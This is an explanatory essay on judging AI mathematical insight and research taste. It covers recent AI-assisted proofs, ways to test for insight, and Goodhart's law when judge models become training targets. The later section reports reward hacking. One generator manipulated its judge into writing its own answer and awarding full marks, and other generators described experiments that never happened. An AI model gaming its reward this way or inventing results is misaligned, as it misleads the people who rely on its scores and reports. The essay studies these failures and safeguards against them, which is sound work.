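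It is also unclear how much of the insight was Claude's. In Quanta Magazine's view, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, needed the expertise of the person guiding it. An earlier attempt, described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), fits that view. In August, a staff member simply asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed. But the model may have improved by November. The August attempt also lacked an idea that was available later, since Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

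Anthropic could run a cleaner comparison. It could give the same model the simplified setting in a hundred separate runs, without Alpöge's later guidance, and count how many produce the chain of lifts. It could then add Alpöge's hints one at a time. Claude would deserve most of the credit for the chain if it appeared in half of the runs without a hint, and Alpöge would deserve most of it if the chain appeared only after the last hint.

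### Connecting a network and finding a curve

The second result concerns finding a *minimum spanning tree*, a standard problem in computer science. Given a set of towns and the cost of every possible road between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s that an algorithm that makes random choices could find one in linear time, meaning that doubling the number of possible roads roughly doubles the work. For decades, they did not know whether an algorithm could do this without randomness.

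On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this that month in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The new ideas matter more here than the new algorithm. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved was as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, without knowing how fast that was. If the new algorithm works only by comparing costs, as the unsolved version of the problem required, then the 2002 method must also run in linear time, and computer scientists had a linear-time algorithm for 24 years without knowing it.

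The statement about who had the ideas is fairly credible, since researchers rarely give away credit they could keep, but it doesn't establish how new the ideas are. To judge that, specialists would have to compare each component with earlier algorithms, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did with research proposals. The number of attempts also matters, because Astra might have found the main idea at once or after thousands of failures.

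The third case offers the weakest evidence of insight. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + Ax + B$. Its *rank* is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed, along with a finite set of others, to build all the rest. Mathematicians have hunted for curves of high rank for decades and don't know whether the rank has a limit. It took them more than 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. The prompt was relatively simple, although both know the field well. By 17 October the record was at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on the social network Mathstodon. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits that curve to Noam Elkies,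 Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li.

These records are easy to check, because Dujella lists 32 points that anyone can put into the equation and test for independence. But the searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to another Quanta Magazine article, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The general approach is to construct a large family of curves that all have many independent points, then search it for members with a few more. A new record could come from faster code, more computing time or a better choice of where to look. Only the last would be a sign of taste, and it would be closer to experimental taste than to conceptual insight. Reporting how many curves each search tested before it succeeded would help separate these explanations.

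### Surprise and reuse

A new idea should surprise experts, and they were surprised in November. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

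These forecasts were about when a proof would appear, so they show that people underestimated AI's progress, not that anyone found the argument surprising. Hardly anyone has been able to follow it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But professional players could see Move 37 on the board, and the idea itself surprised them. Many thought at first that it was a mistake.

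Surprise also fades quickly. P versus NP is another famous open problem, and after the Riemann proof, the market price for its resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction. One common measure of surprise is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability people gave the event beforehand. On that measure, the same resolution would have scored 4.3 at the old price and less than 1 at the new one, whatever ideas it contained.

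An evaluator could measure how surprising an idea is by showing specialists the state of the problem just before the decisive step and asking how likely each of several possible next steps is to work. The specialists must not know which step succeeded or who proposed it. The evaluator would have to do this soon after the discovery, before the answer becomes common knowledge.

Reuse is a slower measure of an idea's value, but it is harder to fake. If an idea is good, other people will apply it to problems that its inventor never considered. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that he never submitted what he considers his most innovative paper to a journal. Its definitions still became the key to his proof of a well-known conjecture, and other mathematicians used them in a 700-page book. A record of reuse would have found this paper, which a count of published theorems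 would have missed.

OpenAI's result of 6 October may be an early case of people reusing an idea from AI, since Alpöge's timeline starts with it and ends with the proof on 16 November. Reuse has the same weaknesses as citation counts, though, and AI systems add another, because a model can apply a lemma in a thousand new proofs without anyone learning anything from it. A test should therefore record whether the people who reused an idea understood it.

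### A short explanation

Many mathematicians would say that an insight is something people can explain to each other. By that standard, nobody has yet found the insight in the Riemann proof. Within two days, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow the structure of the argument but have to trust Lean for its core.

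Progress on such guides is worth measuring. The argument contains an idea if specialists can reduce it to thirty pages that a graduate student can follow, but it may not if every attempt ends in thousands of unrelated cases. Tao expects this kind of work, which he calls *canonicalization*, to become more important. McBurnett quotes his description of a result being "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

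Judging a proof's insight by whether it has a short explanation can mislead in two ways. The person who finds the explanation may have supplied an insight that the original proof lacked, in which case the explainer deserves the credit. A proof can also be full of ideas and still be long. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the major achievements of twentieth-century algebra, fills thousands of pages.

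One practical version of the test is to give specialists a one-page hint and see whether they can rebuild the proof from it. Alpöge's sketch was in effect such a hint, and it did not help the experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine. That may reflect the sketch, which Alpöge wrote in a celebratory style, more than the idea.

### Counting the attempts

A model that finds a proof on its first try has probably understood something. If it finds one after a million tries, it may only have been lucky, and a proof checker makes luck very easy to exploit. Suppose that a model hits on the right approach once in every thousand attempts. The chance that at least one of 2,000 independent attempts succeeds is

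$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

The checker picks out the successful attempt with almost no human effort, so people see a model that solves the problem 86% of the time. Without a checker, someone would have to read 2,000 proposals to find the good one, and the same model would be nearly useless. This is a reason to expect success in mathematics to overstate how well a model would choose research directions in other fields.

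Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, make a similar point when they warn that successes alone hide how many attempts failed and how much computing or human guidance the others needed. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is a rare case with figures. Claude produced about 31 million tokens in two sessions. It proposed 650 ideas in the first, and all of them failed. In the second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself and improved a lower bound on a related quantity. (In its original form, the hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The new bound guarantees that a larger fraction of them do.)

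The 650 failures don't show that Claude lacked insight, since human mathematicians also abandon most of their ideas, usually without writing them down. In *How AI solved an open math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom told Hulick that AI is most useful when it can "explore a thousand dead ends" to find a connection that people have missed. If Claude's later ideas avoided the faults of the earlier ones, it was learning about the problem, but if all 650 failed for the same few reasons, it was guessing. An evaluator could check this by having specialists label why each idea failed, without telling them when it was proposed, and then putting the labels in order.

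Token counts need similar care because they cover both finding an argument and writing it out. Formalising a known argument in Lean can take more tokens than finding a new one, as the Fermat proof suggests. A useful report would give separate totals for exploring, proving and formalising.

### Rediscovering what people already found

For a new result, nobody knows how hard the key idea was to find. *Rediscovery tests* avoid this problem by using a past breakthrough and a model whose training data end before it. Specialists can then say exactly which step was difficult, and researchers can repeat the test many times.

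OpenAI's 2025 report *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* contains a small example involving gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Mathematicians wanted to know how large the steps can be while ensuring that no step improves the result by more than the one before. The first version of their paper proved that steps up to $1/L$ meet this condition and that some steps above $1.75/L$ do not, where $L$ measures how sharply the function's slope can change. GPT-5 read that version and proved that steps up to $1.5/L$ meet the condition. The mathematicians had meanwhile closed the gap in a second version, which proved the same for every step up to $1.75/L$.

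The second version makes GPT-5's result much easier to interpret. The model covered two thirds of the gap with a correct proof, but it did not find the argument that would have closed it. The first version had also given it the question and the two numbers between which the answer lay, so the model did not have to choose a problem.

The same report shows how much a hint can change the outcome. A physicist asked GPT-5 to find the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a black hole. The model failed at first, but succeeded after solving an easier version of the problem, set in empty space. The physicist chose that warm-up, which was arguably the most insightful step. Rediscovery tests should therefore use prompts that are fixed in advance and written by somebody who doesn't know the answer.

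Larger tests would go further back in time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers have started to build models that could be used for such tests. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, so they would be a natural target in mathematics, and Lean could check the proof.

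A failure on such a test would mean little, because there is far less old text than modern text and the resulting model is weak at everything. A success would need careful checking for leaks, since scans of old books can include modern introductions and a catalogue can give the wrong date. The choice of target also gives the model a hint. For example, asking a model trained on text up to 1930 whether every true statement of arithmetic has a proof supplies the question that Gödel became famous for answering.

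Some AI solutions to Erdős problems turned out to have precedents. The models could have learned the earlier solutions in training rather than rediscovering them by accident.

### Scoring the questions

In all three November cases, people chose the problem. Riemann's question was 167 years old, the spanning-tree question had been open for decades, and the search for high ranks was well established. These results therefore can't show whether a model would recognise a question worth asking.

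*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, tries to automate part of that judgement. Their program starts with a few basic definitions and repeatedly makes new ones, proposes conjectures and attempts proofs. The number of possibilities grows quickly, so the program uses a scoring function to estimate how interesting each object is and choose what to develop next. A language model writes many versions of this function, and an evolutionary search keeps the ones that work best. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the evolved functions did better than hand-written ones.

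Here "better" means leading the program to more of the concepts that people already consider important. This is a sensible starting point, since a function that never led to prime numbers would be hard to trust. But it has the same limit as matching proposals to later papers. A program would get no credit for developing a fruitful concept unknown to mathematicians. An evaluator could look for such cases by asking mathematicians whether any of the highest-scoring concepts that match nothing in the textbooks are worth studying.

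Epoch AI takes a simpler approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a 2026 collection of unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematicians rate how notable a solution to each problem would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough, so a model cannot earn a high score by solving many minor problems. But the ratings measure the experts' taste, not the model's. With a small change, the benchmark could also test the model's judgement. It could withhold the ratings, give the model a budget that covers only a few problems, and score it on the total value of those it solves. To do well, the model would have to judge which problems matter and which ones it can solve.

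Claude made an unplanned choice of this kind in August. It was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and ended up improving the bound on a related problem. It then offered to write up the result and recommended that a number theorist check it. A large part of good research is turning from a hopeless question to a related one that can be answered. But Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product, and it is a single case that people heard about because it worked.

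People at the laboratories have mostly made modest claims about this ability. Anthropic concludes in the same post that models like Claude can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas in new and sometimes surprising ways. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Hulick that the models are good at "combining existing things". Neither is a claim that a model can identify which mathematics is worth doing. Alpöge's praise for Claude goes much further, but it concerns how Claude worked on a problem a person had chosen.

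### What mathematicians want from a proof

Whether the Riemann proof is evidence of insight depends partly on what people think mathematics is for. Bessis opens with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." He argues that proving theorems was never the hard part. In his own best work, the hard part was sensing that a certain kind of theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. The proof was then straightforward. On this view, a test that gives a model a precise statement to prove leaves out the most creative part of the work.

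In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) argues that a proof can now exist before anyone understands it, whereas in the past its author had to understand it. The post ends with "Now the work on RH can begin." Persiflage compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf, but concedes in a footnote that this wording gives too little credit and that the achievement is hard to judge.

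Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that most theorems have no direct use, so their importance comes from the value that mathematicians assign to them. When proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians should therefore change what they reward, and outsiders who accuse them of unfairly changing their standards misunderstand the job. Braverman compares mathematicians to appraisers, whom nobody would blame for lowering the price of gold the same day someone learned to make it. A machine can help to explore and evaluate questions, Braverman writes, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

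Braverman's argument is persuasive about who has the authority to decide, but researchers can still measure a model's taste. A model could predict which questions mathematicians will come to value, or suggest questions that they then adopt. The argument does mean that the right answers will change as the community changes its mind, so a benchmark of mathematical taste needs new labels every few years. Etingof and Gerovitch are less categorical. They expect that people will still be needed to formulate and prioritise questions, but they accept that AI may eventually become better at this too.

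There is also a serious case for reading the solved problems as evidence of insight. Williams reports Tao saying in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, the proof contains one of these, even if nobody has managed to describe it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that sceptics could previously suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is now weaker, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch.

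The mathematician Tim Gowers addresses a related doubt, that models only recombine what people have already done. An OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane relied on some highly non-trivial human mathematics, just as human mathematicians build on earlier work. Nobody has credited the solution to a human, and Gowers thinks nobody should, Quanta Magazine reports.

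These arguments make it likely that the Riemann proof contains a new idea, though Tao's expectation could have been wrong. They don't show whether the idea came from Claude, Alpöge or the two together. They also provide little evidence about problem selection. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, but most decisions about what to study can't be tested that way.

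Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities rely less on papers when they hire and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, because a paper no longer proves that its author understands it. An examiner could question a model about its own proof in the same way, asking which assumption could be weakened, where the argument would break down if the problem changed slightly, and what else the method should prove. Lean could check many of the answers. Alpöge has already made one prediction of this last kind, that with more time the method will also settle a broader conjecture called the Extended Riemann Hypothesis.

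## What happens when a measure of taste becomes a training target

Training a model against Lean is fairly safe, because the only way to get a proof accepted is to write a correct one. The other measures of research taste are easier to game. If a judge model scores a model's ideas, the model can raise its score by having better ideas, but also by using words the judge rates highly or repeating whatever scored well last time. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it.

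Training is one way to optimise a measure, and selection is another. A laboratory optimises by selection when it generates a thousand proposals and funds the highest-scoring one, as does a company when it releases whichever version of its model does best on a taste benchmark. Readers of a published taste score therefore need to know how much optimisation went into it.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

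In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can affect scores for research ideas.

Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If a judge's score is an idea's quality plus a random error, the top-ranked idea was probably good and also had a random error in its favor, so it will be worse than its score suggests.

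*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes ideas outside the range where the measure worked. Among ordinary proposals, more detailed experiment plans may well come with better ideas. But a generator rewarded for detail could write plans that list forty datasets without stating a clear research question.

In the *causal* variant, the measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. For example, important methods often have memorable names because people talk about them a lot. A judge that has learned this association will score a weak method higher if it is given a memorable name, even though the name doesn't improve the method.

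In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the measure. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes something close to this. A judge model had to decide whether a generated idea matched the method in a paper's abstract. The generator learned to make the judge write its own idea, compare that idea with the abstract and award full marks. This doesn't require any intent to cheat, since training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

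### The best of a hundred ideas

The cost of regressional Goodhart is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the quality $Q$ of ideas follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is $S = Q + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of quality and varies just as much. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winning idea an expected score of

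$$2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$$

Its expected quality is lower, by a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove in a more general form:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)} \times S = \frac{1}{2} \times 3.5 \approx 1.8$$

Choosing at random would give an expected quality of 0, and a perfect judge would give 2.5. The noisy judge therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, but its score overstates that gain twofold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can correct for them, here by halving every score. The correction gives a realistic expectation but doesn't change which idea wins.

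### Errors with heavy tails

With normal errors, more selection always helps, because very large errors are extremely rare. The best of 10,000 ideas would have an expected score of 5.4 and an expected quality of 2.7. Very large errors are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution.

Suppose instead that the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. Then one idea in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100, while quality rarely exceeds 3. The highest-scoring idea is usually the one with the largest error, and its quality is about average.

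| Ideas to choose from | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0.03 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a measure's errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality and are independent of it, the expected quality of ideas that score above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. A common safeguard in training, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, doesn't rule this out. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores.

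Kwa and colleagues also looked at real reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores from two open models seemed to have light tails, which suggests that the errors do too. The builder of a judge of research ideas could easily run the same check by scoring tens of thousands of generated proposals and seeing whether the highest scores lie further out than a normal distribution predicts.

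Light-tailed errors aren't enough if their size depends on an idea's quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a judge scores very good and very bad ideas perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to overrated middling ideas. Test builders should therefore check a judge's errors separately for weak, middling and strong ideas.

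### How real gains rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for people and called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it from up to 90,000 comparisons, optimised answers against one of these proxies, and had the gold model score the results. The real gain $R$ followed one curve when they picked the best of $n$ answers and another when they used reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to earn more reward:

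$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a $d$ of about 1.9. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

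Regressional Goodhart alone can't make real quality fall, since in the worked example a higher score always means a better idea on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. Their proxy's score kept rising long after the real gain had peaked, so nobody could have found the peak by watching that score. Their proxies barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the TASTE benchmark has only 92 pairs. The threshold may differ for research ideas, but expert labels are scarce by this standard.

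Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the KL divergence $K$ that the trainers allow:

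$$\text{largest possible gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

They proved this for a simplified model and found a close fit in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The law implies that $K$ should grow only with the logarithm of $M$. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the possible gain by just 22%.

Both teams treat the gold model's judgments as the truth, so they measure only the gap between a proxy and its labels. With a judge of research taste, there is also a gap between the labels and the quality of the research, which collecting more labels can't close. A judge trained on ten million citation pairs would predict citations better, and a generator trained against it would get better at whatever attracts citations.

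### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained both a judge and a generator in this way. They drew their 720,341 matched pairs from 2.1 million papers, and 83% of the pairs are in physics. In each pair, one paper leads the other by at least 8 citations and at least 30%. The judge takes both titles and abstracts as input, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct predictions.

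The table shows the accuracy of two Qwen3 models before and after this training. As in Wen and colleagues' test, an answer counts as correct only if it is right in both orders, so guessing would give 25%.

| Test | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same years as the training data | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
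| Citations, biology preprints | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |
| Review scores at the conference ICLR | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Attention online (Altmetric scores) | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

The larger judge slightly beats GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. The gains persist when both papers are linked to the same faculty member, so the judge hasn't simply learned which authors are famous. Versions trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. However, some of the improvement comes from relying less on the order of the papers, which is a more basic skill than taste. The smallest model in the study rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and its starting score was so far below chance that its answers must have depended mostly on that order.

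The review-score test provides some evidence of transfer because it doesn't use citations, but its comparisons are much easier than choosing between two respectable proposals. Tong and colleagues kept only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and the typical pair differs by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, gave the judge a harder test. They reduced recent papers to cards with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan, and included pairs whose review scores differed by as little as half a point. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

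| Pairs in the harder test | Accuracy of Tong and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|
| More-cited and less-cited papers | 60.6% |
| Accepted and rejected conference submissions | 51.6% |
| Human and model-written ideas, labelled by two experts | 20% |
| Two model-written ideas, labelled by two experts | 52% |

The first figure was the highest among the 23 existing evaluators that Xin and colleagues tested, but the judge's skill hardly carried over to anything except citations. Some of the drop may be because the cards differ from the abstracts it was trained on. The last row matters most for training a generator, because that requires the judge to compare model-written ideas with one another. The judge agreed with the experts no more often than random guessing would, while Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with a review prompt, agreed with them 91% of the time. There were only 50 pairs,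 but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

### A generator trained against the judge

Tong and colleagues trained the generator on 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each paper, it wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. The 4-billion-parameter judge compared every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

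After training, the 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version for 81.5% of test papers, and for 83.0% of papers published after the training period. It also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training.

The same three models were the evaluators and decided each comparison by majority vote. Their prompt, which the judge had also used during training, asked which of the two ideas would get more citations. Every evaluation of the generator therefore depended on citations. Tong and colleagues report no human ratings, and they acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas.

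One useful control used a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on citations as the judge. The resulting generator still won 73.0% of comparisons, against 81.5% with the trained judge, so most of the improvement over an even split came without citation training. The untrained judge can predict citations to some extent, with 58.1% accuracy, but the result would look much the same if the generator had mainly learned to produce ideas that language models rate highly. Asking a few researchers to choose between ideas from the two generators and the original model would help separate these explanations.

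### Which distortions have appeared

A generator trained to score well with a citation judge might move towards fashionable topics. One of Tong and colleagues' three published examples fits this pattern. The starting paper was about financial reasoning in language models. Before training, the generator proposed a system that detects when financial documents lack information and asks for it. After training, it proposed "MarketFlow", which keeps adapting to live market data. GLM-5 preferred MarketFlow, partly because it matched current research trends, but a financial analyst might well choose the earlier idea. Three hand-picked examples can't show a general shift, but comparing the topics of a few thousand ideas from before and after training would show whether there was one.

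The judge clearly favours prominent work. It correctly predicted that a report on a new language model with high benchmark scores would get more citations than a formally verified method for learning trajectories, and that a software library would get more than a method for a single task. Used as rewards, such predictions would encourage a generator to propose benchmarks, libraries and anything else that many people have to cite. Nobody has reported whether the generator does this.

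Gemini 3 Pro preferred one of the trained generator's ideas partly because it was "better-branded", which is some evidence that persuasive wording affected its choice. Both before and after training, the generator's abstracts described successful experiments that never took place. The judge learned from real abstracts, in which a strong result may be a good reason to expect citations, so it could easily reward an invented result.

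Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, tried to prevent this. They trained generators to match the individual tastes of two PhD researchers and three language models. A separate model first rewrote each idea in neutral language, and another deducted points for faults such as presenting expected results as facts. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model whose taste they were matching, preferred the full system to a version without the fault-finding model in 69 of 76 cases. It preferred the full system to a version without the neutral rewriting in only 45 of 76, which could be chance. Checking the content therefore seems to matter more than neutralizing the style, at least for that evaluator.

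The best-documented distortion is that proposals become more alike, and it also occurs when the reward comes from real experiments. *REI* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning concentrated a generator's ideas for recommender systems on a few families of methods. Changing the loss function improves the score quickly, so the generator kept proposing such changes and neglected ideas whose benefits might have come later. Trehan and Chopra summarise another system, which was trained on the results of carrying out its ideas. Its average reward rose, but its best ideas didn't improve and its proposals became simpler and more alike.

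Rewarding variety, the obvious remedy, has not worked well so far. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) penalised ideas that shared too many words with those from the previous round of training, but this hardly improved the results. It also rewarded longer reasoning, which stopped the model from shortening its reasoning but didn't raise its total reward.

### Safeguards and their costs

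The most useful safeguard is a different kind of measure that is not used in training. The expert labels in Xin and colleagues' benchmark did this for the citation judge and exposed a weakness that its own tests had missed. But experts cost money, and a measure stops being independent once people use it to choose between versions of a model. Xin and colleagues' own judge, which they trained on reviews, citations and artificial pairs together, illustrates the difficulty. It beat all 23 other evaluators on every test, and one version agreed with the experts on all 50 pairs of human and model-written ideas. However, its training data included pairs of that kind, so it may only be recognising which ideas came from people. If so, a generator trained against it might learn to sound human.

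Carrying out a sample of the ideas is the most convincing check, but it takes the most work. If the trained generator's ideas really turned out better than the original model's 81.5% of the time, about 20 pairs of projects would probably be enough to show it. At the pace of Si and colleagues' researchers, those projects would take about 4,000 hours. If the ideas turned out better only 60% of the time, showing it would take nearly 200 pairs and 40,000 hours. Agents could do the work for much less money, but a project might then fail because of the agent's mistakes rather than a bad idea.

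Private tasks like TasteVal's guard against memorised answers, but they give little protection during training, because a generator can learn a judge's preferences from the rewards alone. Limiting how many scores anyone can request would slow this down, but it would also slow legitimate progress.

Audits catch rule-breaking that scores alone would not reveal, such as the TasteVal submissions that had trained on validation data. *Debate as Reward* reviewed outputs throughout training, found numerous exploits, and tested each improved version of the judge on 177 cases that experts had labelled. Such auditing takes expert time in every round and finds only exploits that somebody recognises. A stricter judge may also lead the generator to subtler exploits.

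The simplest protection is to optimise less. Stopping early is easy to implement but gives up some real improvement, and choosing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality, because the judge's score doesn't show when real quality peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as early stopping. Collecting new labels as training proceeds should help more. Under their formula, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the real gain if the constants stay the same, but this requires $k$ sets of labels.

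Kwa and colleagues suggest keeping the reward within fixed limits so that one extremely high score can't dominate. Tong and colleagues' reward is already limited, because an idea can't win more than all of its comparisons. But the limit doesn't help against a trick that wins every comparison.

### Why a flawed judge can still be worth using

Models may still help people choose ideas. Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models sorted management pitches more accurately than journal editors did, even though journal tiers are a flawed measure of quality. A model can also learn a particular person's taste. In Gu and colleagues' study, a model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's preferences on 80% of pairs, while models trained on the ratings of other language models did so on 46% to 62%. The study's two PhD researchers then preferred the output of generators trained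 against their models to GPT-4.1's output in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Those results are encouraging but could be due to chance.

Using a judge model to pick the best of a few ideas is safer than using its judgments as a training target. Xin and colleagues had their judge pick the best of seven ideas on each of 60 topics, and two experts compared its choices with those of other models. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the judge's choice to GLM-5.2's 69% of the time and to GPT-5.5's 63% of the time. The first result is borderline statistically significant, and the second is not significant.

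The strongest argument for using the noisy judge is that experts have time to read only a few ideas. In the worked example, a perfect expert who reads five of the 100 ideas, chosen at random, picks an idea of quality 1.2 on average. The noisy judge reads all 100, and its top pick averages 1.8. If the expert chooses from the judge's five highest-scoring ideas, the average rises to about 2.3, close to the 2.5 the expert would reach by reading all 100.

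That calculation assumes normal errors. If the errors were heavy-tailed, the shortlist would consist mostly of the proposals the judge overrated most, and the expert would gain little from it. But the expert would know that the judge had stopped working after reading five polished, empty proposals in a row.

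## Reading the trends and what forecasts make of them

Forecasters who extend a trend in research taste for years beyond the data get no early sign that it has stopped holding, whereas an expert who reads a judge model's shortlist soon notices when the judge has stopped working. TasteVal's trend needs particular care because forecasters can put its compute multiplier directly into models of AI progress.

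### Two trends from the same runs

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the models that were at the frontier at release, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 5.5. The table gives the doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before 11 December 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14.0 months (6.6–54) | 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) |
| Performance multiplier (final score) | 14.6 months (8.4–29.8) | No significant change |

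Taken alone, the first row suggests that progress became almost five times as fast in December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, while the second suggests no change in pace. Diminishing returns explain most of the difference.

Suppose that each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to a researcher's score, and that the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. The expert would have had 0.9 after 20 hours and 0.8 after 10. A model that is twice as efficient reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1, while a model that is 16 times as efficient finishes at only 1.4. A final score of $s$ therefore goes with a compute multiplier of

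$$m = 2^{(s-1)/0.1}$$

and every extra 0.1 doubles the multiplier. A small gain in score is a large gain in compute.

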